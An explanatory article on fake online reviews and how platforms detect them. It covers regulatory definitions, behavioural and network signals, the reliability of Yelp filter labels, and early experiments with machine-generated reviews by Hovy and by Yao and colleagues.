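# Machine-generated reviews and fraud detection based on reviewer activity

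## What a fake review is and what platforms record about it

Customers post reviews of products, services and businesses on shopping sites, travel sites and dedicated review platforms. Other customers use these reviews to decide where to spend money, so sellers have a reason to plant good reviews of their own business and bad ones of a competitor's. A fake review is one that is meant to mislead and does not report a real experience of the product or service, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

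Until recently, people wrote nearly all convincing fake reviews, often for pay. Many detection systems judge the reviewer's behaviour more than the wording. Language models, programs that can generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have made the writing almost free, and software can also choose which account posts each review and when. How much behaviour-based detectors can still catch is an open question, and depends a good deal on what a platform records.

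Regulators define a fake review by whether the reviewer had the experience it describes. *Fake reviews* (2025), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains a new legal ban, defines one as a review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The reviewer need not have paid for anything. Someone who received a gift can review it honestly, and so can a guest who left a hotel early because it felt unsafe. In the United States, the FTC (2024), the federal consumer protection agency, banned reviews whose supposed author does not exist, reviews whose author never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent what happened when the author did use it. A star rating without text counts as a review under that rule. According to FTC staff, the ban does not cover reviewers who had the experience and only pretend to have liked it.

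Payment alone does not make a review fake either. A diner who gets a free dessert for an honest review is still describing a real meal, though in Britain it is illegal to hide the reward. However, *Fraud Review Detection*, a survey by Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues (2021), defines a fraudster as a user whom a business pays, which would exclude an owner's cousin who reviews an invented meal as a favour.

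### One review and the record behind it

In an invented example, Ana eats at a small restaurant, the Copper Pot, on a Friday evening. On Saturday morning she opens a review platform's app on her phone, picks four stars out of five and types sixty words about the lamb and the slow service. When she submits the review, her phone sends the text and rating to the platform's servers. Software there can display the review, set it aside or pass it to staff. Ana's review appears a few minutes later.

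The platform can now hold a good deal more than a visitor to the page sees. The details vary from site to site, but a typical division looks like this:

| Record | What the platform can hold | What an outside researcher can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The sixty words, and any later edits | The current version |
| Rating | Four stars | Four stars |
| Time | The moment of posting, to the second | Often only the date |
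| Account age | The moment Ana signed up | Sometimes a month or year |
| Account history | Every review, login and deletion | Reviews still on public display |
| Network address | The address from which her phone connected | Nothing |
| Device | The type of phone and the app version | Almost always nothing |
| Purchase record | A booking or order, if she made it through the platform | At most a "verified" badge |

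Everything in the table except the text is metadata. The pattern that an account's actions leave in the metadata is its behavioural trace.

A missing purchase record is weak evidence that a restaurant review is fake. Some review sites run a closed system, in which only confirmed buyers can post. The CMA describes one arrangement in which a shop's order system sends the review site a feed of all its sales. But Ana paid a waiter, and the platform has no evidence that she was there unless she booked through it.

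Public research data contain even less detail. Many researchers use a collection from Yelp, an American platform for reviews of local businesses, that contains 608,598 reviews of 5,044 businesses by 260,277 users. For each review, it gives the text, the rating, the date, a user number and a business number, according to Shehnepoor and colleagues. None of the seventeen data sets in their overview includes network addresses. The closest is a data set from the Chinese retailer JD, which records whether the reviewer used a mobile device. Yelp itself has far more data. In 2020 it described software that analyses "hundreds of signals" from reviews, businesses and reviewers. A published detector's failure on public metadata therefore does not show that the platform's own detector would fail on the full record.

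### Honest or fake, person or machine

Ana wrote her review herself after a real dinner. Suppose instead that she is unsure of her English, so she gives a language model a few notes about the lamb and the wait, reads the paragraph it produces, and posts it. Her review is now machine-generated, meaning that a language model produced the text, but it is still honest because the dinner happened as the review describes.

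In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved an order that barred Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC later set that order aside. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* treats an editable first draft of a review as a legitimate use of the tool. It also notes that the original complaint alleged that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published them. Generating that many reviews is suspicious, but it is not enough to establish fraud.

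Now suppose the owner of the Copper Pot pays a stranger in another city to praise a meal the stranger never ate. The result is a fake review written by a person. A campaign is a set of fake reviews that one organiser posts for one purpose, and it is usually called crowdturfing when many paid workers, recruited online, carry it out. The owner could instead have a language model write forty fake reviews and post them from controlled accounts, which are accounts that the organiser of a campaign created, bought or took over. The CMA's examples of illegal commissioning include buying software-generated reviews that look like the work of individual consumers.

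If a diner complains in a review, the owner offers a refund, and the diner then rewrites the review to remove the complaint, the revised review is fake in the regulators' sense. But the account, visit and device are all genuine, so metadata would give a detector little evidence that the review is fake. Evidence about who wrote a review also doesn't show how the account behaved, because a paid worker can paste in machine-generated text by hand, and a script can post text that a person wrote.

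For the same reason, detecting machine authorship and detecting fraud are different tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, with 60 of the fakes written by people and 40 by a language model. Suppose also that a language model helped with 200 of the 900 honest reviews. A perfect detector of machine-generated text would flag 240 reviews, 200 of them honest, and would miss 60 of the 100 fakes. The number of errors depends on these invented proportions, but better recognition of machine text cannot eliminate the errors by itself.

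A platform may still choose to act on whether a person or a machine wrote a review. Yelp reported that its automated systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025. An unknown number of these may have come from honest customers who used AI to help write them.

### Three families of detector

A text-based detector classifies reviews by their wording alone. Simpler versions count words, short phrases or parts of speech and learn which counts are associated with fakes. Newer ones use a neural network to turn the whole text into a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, then classify those numbers. Both rely on the assumption that people who invent an experience write about it differently from people who had one. Because these detectors need only the text, anyone can build and run one, and they can classify an account's first review. They are also the most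 directly affected by a change in who or what writes the reviews.

Activity-based detectors judge reviews by metadata and reviewer behaviour, such as how many reviews an account has posted and what share of its ratings are negative. They would treat a review the same way if it were written in another language. This approach relies on the assumption that deceiving people at scale requires unusual behaviour, whatever the reviews say. It also requires earlier data. Shehnepoor and colleagues discuss the "cold-start problem" of judging with little or no such data, and suggest that network and hardware addresses could help.

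A graph-based detector judges reviews by the links among reviewers, reviews and products. It treats each reviewer and each business as a point and each review as a line between two points. If 31 accounts have all reviewed the same nine restaurants in different cities, the overlap is odd even though each account looks ordinary alone. Many graph-based methods also treat an account as more suspect when the points it is linked to are suspect. Detectors based on graphs, text and activity overlap in practice, since a graph can include text and activity data at its points, and many systems combine wording with metadata.

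### Scoring a detector

Take the same 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake, and run a detector that looks for fraud. Suppose it gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are of the kind the detector is meant to find, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of all reviews of that kind that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The perfect detector of machine text in the earlier example would be a poor fraud detector, with a precision of 17% and a recall of 40%.

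The F-score combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-score for the counts in the table is 0.73. Because it is a harmonic mean, it is low when either precision or recall is low. A detector that flags all 1,000 reviews has perfect recall but a precision of 10%, so its F-score is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55. Accuracy, the share of all reviews that the detector classifies correctly, is higher at 94%, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 90%.

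Most detectors give each review a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which reviews are flagged. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without a cutoff. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake review above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine reviews score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a genuine review, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

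Precision depends heavily on how common fakes are. If a detector's error rates on fake and honest reviews stay the same, its precision can be about 95% on a test set that is half fake, as in many experiments, but only about 15% on a platform where one review in a hundred is fake. Most of the reviews it flags there are honest. Recall and AUC are the same in both cases. A detector that scores well on a balanced laboratory test can therefore be unusable on a live site.

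### Where the labels come from

All of these measures assume that someone knows which reviews are fake. Researchers train or test detectors against ground truth, a set of reviews labeled fake or genuine, but such labels are scarce. Shehnepoor and colleagues compare reviews with other kinds of deceptive content. Security companies keep blacklists of malicious links, and fact-checkers can often test a false news story against public facts, but nobody can look up whether the service was slow on Friday. The survey reports that even expert judges find it hard to tell fake reviews from genuine ones. This is a problem because several of the data sets it lists take their labels from human judges. In rare cases, the people who committed the fraud provide the labels, as with a set of 341,993 Google reviews. Usually, researchers rely on three sources.

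One source of labels for fake reviews is a platform's own filter. Yelp sorts reviews into recommended and not recommended and leaves both on view, so researchers can collect them and treat the ones not recommended as fake. Yelp reported that of the roughly 21 million reviews users contributed in 2024, its software recommended about 78% and did not recommend 18%, while staff removed 3%. This gives researchers a large dataset with real accounts and real dates. But Yelp describes the software as a way to surface helpful and reliable content, which is a wider aim than catching fakes, so honest reviews can be labeled fake, and any fakes that get past the filter are labeled genuine. If the filter weighs account activity, an activity-based detector can also score well on these labels just by imitating the filter.

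Researchers can also commission fake reviews. A well-known collection pairs 400 five-star reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 fakes written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers know which reviews they commissioned, but they only presume that the others are genuine. Critics say that such workers know little about the hotels and lack the motives of people who write fakes for a living. The commissioned reviews were also never part of a campaign on a live platform, so they lack the account histories that an activity-based detector needs.

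In the newest method, researchers generate the reviews themselves with a language model. This is cheap, and one public collection contains 20,000 generated product reviews alongside 20,000 real ones. The labels are certain here as well, but only about whether a machine wrote the review. Any fakes written by people among the "real" reviews are labelled genuine, and a detector that separates the two halves perfectly may have learned nothing about fraud. Generated reviews have no posting history either, so researchers who test an activity-based detector on them have to invent the accounts, dates and ratings, and the result depends on how realistic these are.

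## What reviewer activity revealed about human-written fake reviews

Researchers began to study reviewers' activity because the review texts alone gave them too little information. Early studies, from 2008 on, treated duplicate reviews as fake, which missed anyone who wrote something new each time. But being paid to write fake reviews affects how often a person posts, when, and with what rating. During the 2010s researchers measured these effects in human writers on Amazon and Yelp.

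### The main signals

*Spotting Opinion Spammers using Behavioral Footprints* (Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) defined most of the usual signals exactly and applied them to 985,765 Amazon reviews from 50,704 accounts, each with at least three reviews.

**Most reviews in one day.** A worker who earns a fixed sum per review does better by writing several at a sitting. The signal is the account's busiest day, scaled by the busiest day of any account in the data:

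daily maximum = most reviews by the account in one day / highest such number for any account

The highest number in the Amazon data was 21, so an account that once posted seven reviews in a day scores 0.33.

**Deviation from the product's mean rating.** The client is usually paying for a rating that honest customers are not giving. For a single review,

deviation = |stars given − mean stars from the product's other reviewers| / 4

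where 4 is the largest possible gap on a five-star scale. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a review as deviant above 0.63, or about two and a half stars. Suppose the Copper Pot, the invented restaurant from earlier, averages 3.9 stars. A competitor's one-star fake scores 0.73, but a five-star fake from the owner scores only 0.28. The signal therefore catches attacks on good businesses and praise for bad ones, and misses praise for a business that is already fairly popular.

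**Share of extreme ratings.** A three-star review does little for a client who wants to move an average, so paid workers mostly give one star or five:

extreme share = the account's one-star and five-star reviews / all of its reviews

**Similarity among an account's own reviews.** Inventing a new experience every time is slow, and workers save effort by reusing their own text. To measure this, researchers turn each review into a list of word counts and compare two lists, x and y, by their cosine:

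cosine(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine between two reviews is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. An account's score is the highest cosine between any two of its reviews. This signal needs the text, so it isn't strictly metadata, but it compares only reviews from the same account, and researchers have generally counted it as behaviour.

**How early a review appears.** The first few reviews can decide how a new product sells, and there are no honest ratings yet to dilute them, so clients want their fakes at launch. The score falls from 1 on launch day to 0 after seven months:

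earliness = 1 − (time from launch to review / seven months)

Reviews above 0.69, which means roughly the first nine weeks, counted as early.

**Bursts.** An organiser who recruits twenty workers for one product tends to get twenty reviews within days. A burst on a product's page is ambiguous, though, because a television mention can produce one too. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a related pattern in the accounts, which paid workers often use briefly and then drop, for instance once a platform starts hiding their reviews:

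brevity = 1 − (time from first to last review / 28 days)

An account active for longer than 28 days scores 0. In *BIRDNEST*, Hooi, Shah and colleagues (2015) treated short bursts and skewed ratings as the two usual signs of fraud. They combined both in one model so that it could still work when a fraudster showed only one.

Mukherjee and colleagues had no labels for their Amazon accounts. Their model assumed that reviews come from two groups with different habits, and estimated the groups and the habits together. It produced these averages:

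| Signal | Likely spam | Other |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most reviews in one day, scaled | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Share of reviews that deviate strongly | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share of reviews with one or five stars | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Highest similarity among own reviews | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Share of reviews posted early | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Brevity of the account's activity | 0.75 | 0.10 |

A brevity of 0.75 corresponds to about one week between an account's first and last review. Some other signals were weaker. For example, being the first to review a product hardly separated the groups (0.36 against 0.29), probably because honest enthusiasts also rush to review new products.

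The gaps in the table partly result from the method, since the model sorted the reviews by these same signals. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on wording alone to separate the reviews of the most suspect 5% of accounts from those of the least suspect 5%, and it was right 77% of the time. When they split a set of suspect accounts in two at random, a similar classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking reflected more than differences in personal style.

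Three employees of online shopping companies also judged accounts from different parts of the ranking. On average, they labelled as spammers 39 of 50 accounts from the top, about five of 50 from the middle and none of 50 from the bottom. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the judges saw each account's posting history and had a briefing on known warning signs, so they were partly applying the ideas behind the model.

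### Words against activity on Yelp

The comparison that most favoured reviewer activity over wording used Yelp's public list of filtered reviews. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) collected 64,195 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered about 14% of them, and the researchers treated these as fake.

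The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes, on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. One version used single words and pairs of adjacent words. Another used five facts about the reviewer: the most reviews in one day, the share of positive ratings, the average review length, the average deviation from other people's ratings, and the highest similarity between two of the reviewer's own reviews. A third used both sets. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

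| Evidence | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words and word pairs | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Reviewer activity | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Detectors that used reviewer activity were 15 to 19 percentage points more accurate than those that used wording, and combining the two added only another two to three points. The weak result for wording was surprising because the same approach had reached about 90% accuracy on the Mechanical Turk hotel reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated that experiment and got 88.8%, so their implementation was not at fault. When they trained detectors on the Mechanical Turk fakes and tested them on Yelp's hotel reviews, accuracy dropped to between 52% and 55%.

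Their explanation is that the Mechanical Turk workers, at one dollar a review, were not good at faking. The word frequencies in their fakes differed from those in real reviews about twice as much as the frequencies in Yelp's filtered reviews did. On this account, people who fake reviews on a live site know the business and care about the result, so they write much as honest customers do and overuse only a small number of words. Their posting habits still differed. Three quarters of the people with a filtered review had posted six or more reviews on some day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three. (These counts must include reviews from outside the sample, which holds fewer than two reviews per person.)

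When the researchers removed one signal at a time from the combined detector, accuracy fell most without review length, by about five points for hotels and four for restaurants. Removing the share of positive ratings caused the next largest drop. Review length is a habit of the reviewer, but it is also a property of the text, so part of the advantage attributed to reviewer activity came from what people wrote.

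The balanced test also overstates how precise the detector would be in practice. Yelp had filtered only 14.1% of the hotel reviews. If the activity detector made errors at the same rates in that natural mix, its precision would fall from 82% to about 43%, meaning that Yelp had not filtered more than half of the reviews it flagged.

### Joining metadata with the review network

By 2015 researchers had used wording, behaviour and the links between reviewers and products to detect fake reviews with some success, but mostly separately. *Collective Opinion Spam Detection* (Rayana and Akoglu, 2015) combined these signals in a system called SpEagle. It uses the text, time and rating of each review to set a starting level of suspicion, then spreads that suspicion through the network of reviewers, reviews and products. SpEagle ranks reviewers and reviews by suspicion and flags the products that fraudsters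 have targeted.

The method for spreading suspicion is called belief propagation. Danilchenko, Segal and Vilenchik (2022), in *Opinion Spam Detection*, describe it for a simpler network in which a line connects any two people who reviewed the same business. Each person i has a starting probability φ of being a spammer or not, and each line between i and j has a value ψ for how likely the two are to be of the same kind. The probability of a complete set of labels s for everyone is then

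Pr(s) = (1/Z) × ∏ φᵢ(sᵢ) × ∏ ψᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where the first product runs over people, the second over lines, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With n people there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, far too many to check. So the algorithm approximates: each person's point in the network repeatedly passes its current estimate to its neighbours, which adjust theirs. In a network with loops the estimates need not settle, and researchers simply stop after a fixed number of rounds.

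In an invented example, account A has a neutral history, so its chance of being a spammer starts at 50%. A reviewed the same restaurant as account B, which is 90% likely to be a spammer based on its metadata, and the two have an 80% chance of being the same kind of account. B's message to A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which raises A's chance to 74%. A second neighbour like B would raise it to 0.74² / (0.74² + 0.26²), or 89%.

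SpEagle clearly outperformed FraudEagle, an earlier system that ran belief propagation with less metadata. Danilchenko and colleagues later had a program learn both kinds of value from a few labelled accounts. With labels for at most 2.5% of the reviewers in a set of Chicago reviews, they reached an AUC of 0.754. When they instead gave the algorithm correct information about whether selected pairs of reviewers were of the same kind, the AUC came close to 1. The network is therefore very informative if the links are right, but it is hard to judge from metadata whether a link reflects collusion or shared tastes.

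Rayana and Akoglu's Yelp collections became standard test data. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020), which grew out of an undergraduate project at Dublin City University, used the largest, with 78,346 filtered reviews and as many unfiltered ones. In its feature tests, data about the reviewer were the most predictive, while the proportions of different parts of speech and positive and negative words did not help. Posting more than two reviews in a day suggested deception, while an average review length of over 1,000 characters and a wide spread of star ratings suggested an honest reviewer.

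The best detectors in that study combined the review's words with these reviewer features and reached 73% accuracy, well below the 86% from 2013. The data may explain some of the difference. The collection averages 2.3 reviews per person and covers only the sampled restaurants, so a worker who posted ten reviews in a day across the country might appear in it once.

### The problem with Yelp's labels

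All of these Yelp studies took their labels from Yelp's filter. Mukherjee and colleagues inferred from the high accuracy of their activity signals that Yelp probably filters by behaviour. If so, the test is partly circular, a problem they came close to stating. The 83% would then measure how well five public signals imitate the filter more than how well they find fraud.

As a precaution, the researchers left out friend counts, usefulness votes and the number of reviews on an account, because a filtered review attracts fewer votes and friends, and its author may give up the account. This keeps the filter's effects out of the data, but it doesn't help if the filter itself used posting rates and ratings.

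Mukherjee and colleagues also gave three reasons to trust the labels: wording alone separated filtered from unfiltered reviews better than chance, the behaviours they measured seemed unlikely in honest reviewers, and Yelp was unlikely to have kept a useless filter for seven years. The first reason is the strongest because it does not depend on behaviour, but a filter that mostly hid brief reviews by newcomers could also produce a difference in wording. Stony Brook University, which distributes the largest collection, calls the labels "near" ground truth and cites a 2011 magazine article as evidence that the filter is accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the same article.

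Later evidence made the labels look less reliable. For *Reviews in Motion* (2022), Amos, Maio and colleagues went back in 2020 to the businesses that Mukherjee and colleagues had sampled in 2012. Yelp now recommended 41.3% of the reviews that it had not recommended in 2012 and that were still on the site. Only 3.9% had gone from recommended to not recommended. Yelp's later decisions are not necessarily right, and some of the worst reviews may have disappeared from the site. But a detector trained on the 2012 labels learned to classify as fake many reviews that Yelp later recommended.

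Yelp also tends to put all of a reviewer's reviews in the same class. Amos and colleagues looked at 1,175 cases in which a reviewer with several reviews had one reclassified, and in 924 of them all of that reviewer's reviews ended up together. If Yelp labels whole accounts, facts about the account will predict the labels better than the words of any single review, whether or not the account is fraudulent. Some of activity's 15-to-19-point advantage over wording could come from this alone.

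The activity signals still have some use. The Amazon accounts with seven reviews in a day and near-identical texts are hard to explain innocently, and the study that found them used no Yelp labels. But the Yelp work could not provide a good estimate of how many real fakes the signals catch, because researchers needed to identify review buyers without relying on a filter.

### Sellers who recruited on Facebook

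Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found evidence of fake reviews in private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. They describe the usual arrangement in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022). A seller posts a picture of a product, a recruit buys it on Amazon and leaves a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price, sometimes with a small commission. The purchase is real, so the review can carry Amazon's verified-purchase badge. The researchers identified about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited this way and tracked the products' reviews, ratings and sales ranks on Amazon.

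Average ratings and the number of reviews rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers, but the increase was short-lived. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products, which suggests that many customers were dissatisfied with poor products. But the sellers varied, and some of their products already had many reviews and high average ratings. A paid five-star review of such a product barely deviates from the average, so its rating does little to help identify it as fake.

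The links among products were much more useful. In *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (2022), the same three researchers, with Gijs Overgoor and Ali Tosyali, built a network of products, linking any two that shared reviewers. The products whose sellers had recruited on Facebook formed tight clusters. A detector trained on features of this network could identify these products accurately. Methods that used no labels and only looked for dense clusters could also find many of the fake-review buyers.

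The clusters form because sellers recruit from the same limited pool of people. If, for example, two unrelated sellers each recruit 100 reviewers at random from a group of 5,000, they will share an average of 100 × 100 / 5,000 = 2 reviewers. If two ordinary products each draw 100 reviewers at random from five million customers, they will share an average of 0.002, a thousand times fewer. Real customers don't choose at random, so related products such as a phone case and a charger will share some buyers. But repeated overlap among the reviewers of unrelated products, such as a garlic press, a dog lead and a desk lamp, is much harder to explain.

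A seller who buys reviews can ask for different wording, slower posting or an occasional four-star rating, but cannot easily find out which other products the recruits have been paid to review, or stop them from taking more jobs. He and colleagues therefore argue that network features are harder to manipulate than text or metadata. Their argument depends on a shared pool of human recruits, and it is a separate question whether it also applies to accounts controlled by software.

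These labels also have gaps. A Facebook post shows that a product's seller was trying to buy reviews, but not which of the product's reviews the seller paid for, and the seller of a product in the comparison group may have bought reviews somewhere the researchers were not looking. Even so, the evidence against the sellers came from their own advertisements and did not depend on Amazon's judgement of the reviewers.

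## The first experiments with automatically generated reviews

The Amazon sellers on Facebook recruited people to write reviews, which cost money and left traces in the network of shared reviewers. Two studies, in 2016 and 2017, examined what might happen if a program wrote the reviews instead. Both focused on the text, although the earlier one also gave its detector a few facts about the supposed reviewer.

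### Reviews that fit their author's profile

A crude generator can produce a fluent review that doesn't suit the account posting it. Hovy (2016), in *The Enemy in Your Own Camp*, measured how much this mismatch helps a detector and how much of that help disappears when the generator avoids it. The data were 120,976 reviews from Trustpilot, a review site for online businesses, each with the reviewer's age and gender and the business's category. Hovy set aside 10,000 reviews for testing and built two generators from the rest.

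The plain generator was a 7-gram model. It counts which words follow each sequence of six words in real reviews, then writes by repeatedly drawing a next word in proportion to those counts. The probability of a review S with words w₁, w₂ and so on is

P(S) = ∏ P(wᵢ | the six words before wᵢ)

A window of seven words is long enough to produce fluent sentences, but it doesn't keep a review on one subject. Hovy gave each of these reviews a random profile, as a careless fraudster might. One was supposed to be a hotel review by a woman aged 30 to 45, but the text was about printer toner.

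The other generator chose the profile first. It drew a gender G, then an age group A typical of that gender, then a business category C typical of both, and only then the words:

P(S, G, A, C) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(C | G, A) × ∏ P(wᵢ | the six words before wᵢ, G, A, C)

The program learned from real reviews for each combination of gender, age and category, so its reviews tended to suit the people who had supposedly written them. But this gave it fewer reviews to learn from for each combination, which made it more likely to copy them. Hovy removed duplicates before the test.

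The detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from many features to estimate the probability that a review is fake. One version used only words and phrases of up to four words. Another also used the profile, partly through a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a category c occur together with how often they would by chance:

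PMI(c, w) = log [P(c, w) / (P(c) × P(w))]

Suppose 10% of reviews are about hotels and 1% contain the word "pillow". If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of reviews would be hotel reviews with that word. If the real figure is 0.5%, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is positive. A supposed hotel review full of words like "toner" gets a low average PMI.

Hovy tested both versions on 10,000 real reviews mixed with either 1,600 or 10,000 generated ones. The F-scores were:

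| Fakes in the test | Detector used | Random profile | Matching profile |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | Words only | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| 1,600 | Words and profile | 0.924 | 0.889 |
| 10,000 | Words only | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| 10,000 | Words and profile | 0.884 | 0.774 |

In the balanced test, adding profile data raised the detector's F-score by 0.16 when the profiles were random but by only 0.02 when they matched the text. When the detector used words alone, it was slightly better at catching the reviews with matching profiles, so matching helped reviews evade detection only when the detector checked the text against the profile.

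People did much worse. Hovy asked 76 online workers to judge 200 reviews, half of them real and half from the profile-matching generator, and 87% of their answers were "real". Their F-score was 0.64 without the profile and 0.65 with it. Hovy must have calculated the F-score for recognising real reviews, because people who call only 13% of reviews fake, when half are, cannot score above 0.41 at finding fakes, even if all the reviews they call fake are fake. Someone who answered "real" every time would have scored 0.67.

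Hovy does not specify which class the detector's F-scores in the table refer to. If they also measure the recognition of real reviews, a detector that called every review real would score 0.93 in the test with 1,600 fakes, as high as the best detector there. It would score only 0.67 in the balanced test, where all four results are higher, so the balanced test is more reliable.

The study is an early warning against relying on metadata that a fraudster can invent. A consistency check adds little against a fraudster who anticipates it, though it works well against one who ignores it. But age, gender and category are attached to a single review and are a small part of what a platform records. Hovy's invented reviewers had no posting history, so the experiment did not test the activity signals that had worked on Amazon and Yelp.

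### A network that writes one character at a time

The following year, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) at the University of Chicago tried a more powerful kind of language model. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* examined whether software could replace the paid writers in a crowdturfing campaign. Earlier research had put the price of a fake Yelp review at $1 to $10, and the average price in 20 advertisements the group sampled from an online forum was $19.60. A program that wrote equally good reviews would remove that cost.

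They used a recurrent neural network, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of what it has read. Theirs worked on single characters. During training, the network reads a character, updates its memory, which is a long list of numbers, and gives every possible next character a score. The training software compares these scores with the character that actually comes next and adjusts the network so that the right one would have scored higher. After "t", "h" and "i", for example, the right answer might be "s". With enough repetition, the network learns to estimate

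P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next character given all the characters so far. Nobody supplies spelling or grammar rules. The network picks up whatever regularities help it predict.

The network was trained on 617,000 five-star reviews of 27,000 restaurants, about 304 million characters in all, from a collection that Yelp had released for research. Because every review in the set was enthusiastic, the network's output was too. Training took about 72 hours on a computer with one graphics card. To write a review, the program draws a character at random according to the network's probabilities, feeds it back into the network, and repeats this until the network produces a marker that ends the review.

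A setting called temperature controls how adventurous these draws are. If oₖ is the network's score for character k and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing k is

P(k) = exp(oₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all possible characters. Suppose only three characters are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 0.1 the program chooses the top character almost every time. Low temperatures therefore give safe, repetitive text. At 0.1, one of the reviews praised the service and the food as "always great" and then praised the food as "always great" again. At 1.0 the text was more varied and made more mistakes. One review of a veggie burger ended "It was so delicious that I didn't spell it!!"

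The network received no information about the restaurant its review was meant to praise, so a separate program adjusted the nouns. Given the topic word "food", this program used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to find food-related nouns in existing reviews of the target restaurant. It then replaced the food words in the generated review with some of these nouns. In the paper's example, a review that suited a Japanese restaurant becomes one for an Italian restaurant when "sushi", "salmon" and "ramen" change to "asparagus", "scallops" and "pasta". The program changed at least one word in 98.4% of the reviews.

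Swapping nouns without regard to the rest of the sentence can produce nonsense. In *Stay On-Topic*, Juuti, Sun and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the system from the original paper and emails with its creators. Their version changed "garlic knots for breakfast" into "garlic knots for sushi".

### Tests against software and readers

Yao and colleagues first tested whether an existing kind of text-based detector would catch machine-generated reviews. They trained a support vector machine on Yelp's filtered and unfiltered reviews, using 77 text features, including average word length, the share of verbs, the similarity between sentences, and 62 counts from a commercial program that sorts words into psychological categories. They then replaced the filtered reviews with generated ones, 249,612 at each temperature, and kept 1.83 million unfiltered reviews as the real ones.

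The detector did worst at a temperature of 1.0, with a precision of 18.48% and a recall of 58.37%. Generated reviews made up 12% of the set, so flagging at random would have given a precision of 12%. These figures imply that the detector also flagged about 35% of the real reviews, which is too many for practical use.

However, this detector was trained on human-written reviews that Yelp had filtered, and wording was already weak evidence on Yelp, as the previous section described. Yao and colleagues do not report how well the detector found filtered reviews written by people. The result shows that an ordinary text-based detector of the time would not have stopped the generated reviews, but it does not show how much harder they were to catch than human-written fakes.

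The effect of temperature is easier to interpret. At low temperatures, the averages of features such as word length and the share of positive words differed clearly from those of real reviews. As the temperature rose, the averages moved towards the real ones, leaving a smaller difference for a detector that relies on them.

A network trained on 617,000 reviews might also simply repeat them. To check this, Yao and colleagues used a standard plagiarism method that reduces each text to a set of short fingerprints and compares the sets:

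similarity(A, B) = fingerprints in both A and B / fingerprints in either A or B

The researchers compared 10,000 generated reviews with the entire training collection. These are the best conditions for a plagiarism checker, because the collection contains any review the network could have copied. They set the threshold so that 95% of real reviews would pass, and 96% of the reviews generated at temperature 1.0 passed. By this measure, the network copied no more than ordinary customers do when they use the same stock phrases.

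Workers recruited on Mechanical Turk took the reader surveys. Each survey showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, zero to five of them machine-generated, and asked the worker to mark any that seemed fake. There were 600 surveys covering 40 restaurants and five temperatures, and the researchers discarded six in which the worker failed to mark a string of random characters. Readers did worst at a temperature of 0.7, with a precision of 40.6% and a recall of 16.2%. They were more suspicious of repetition than of odd spelling or grammar, so more varied text fooled them more often.

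Yao and colleagues describe the generated reviews as "effectively indistinguishable" from real ones, which is slightly too strong. About one review in eight was generated, so marking reviews as fake at random would have been right 12.5% of the time. Readers were right about 40.6% of the reviews they marked, so they could detect some of the generated ones. But they marked only about one review in 20 and missed five out of six generated ones, which would be good enough for a fraudster.

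Readers are better at spotting generated reviews when they are prepared. Juuti and colleagues gave 20 people with a computing education some practice at telling generated reviews from real ones, then showed them sets of 30 short reviews and told them that exactly four in each set were generated. They found 61% of the reviews from the rebuilt Chicago system, compared with 13% expected from guessing. The rebuilt system may have been worse than the original, but the difference in instructions probably matters more. Someone choosing a restaurant is more like the Mechanical Turk workers than the trained readers, and has not even been asked to look for fakes.

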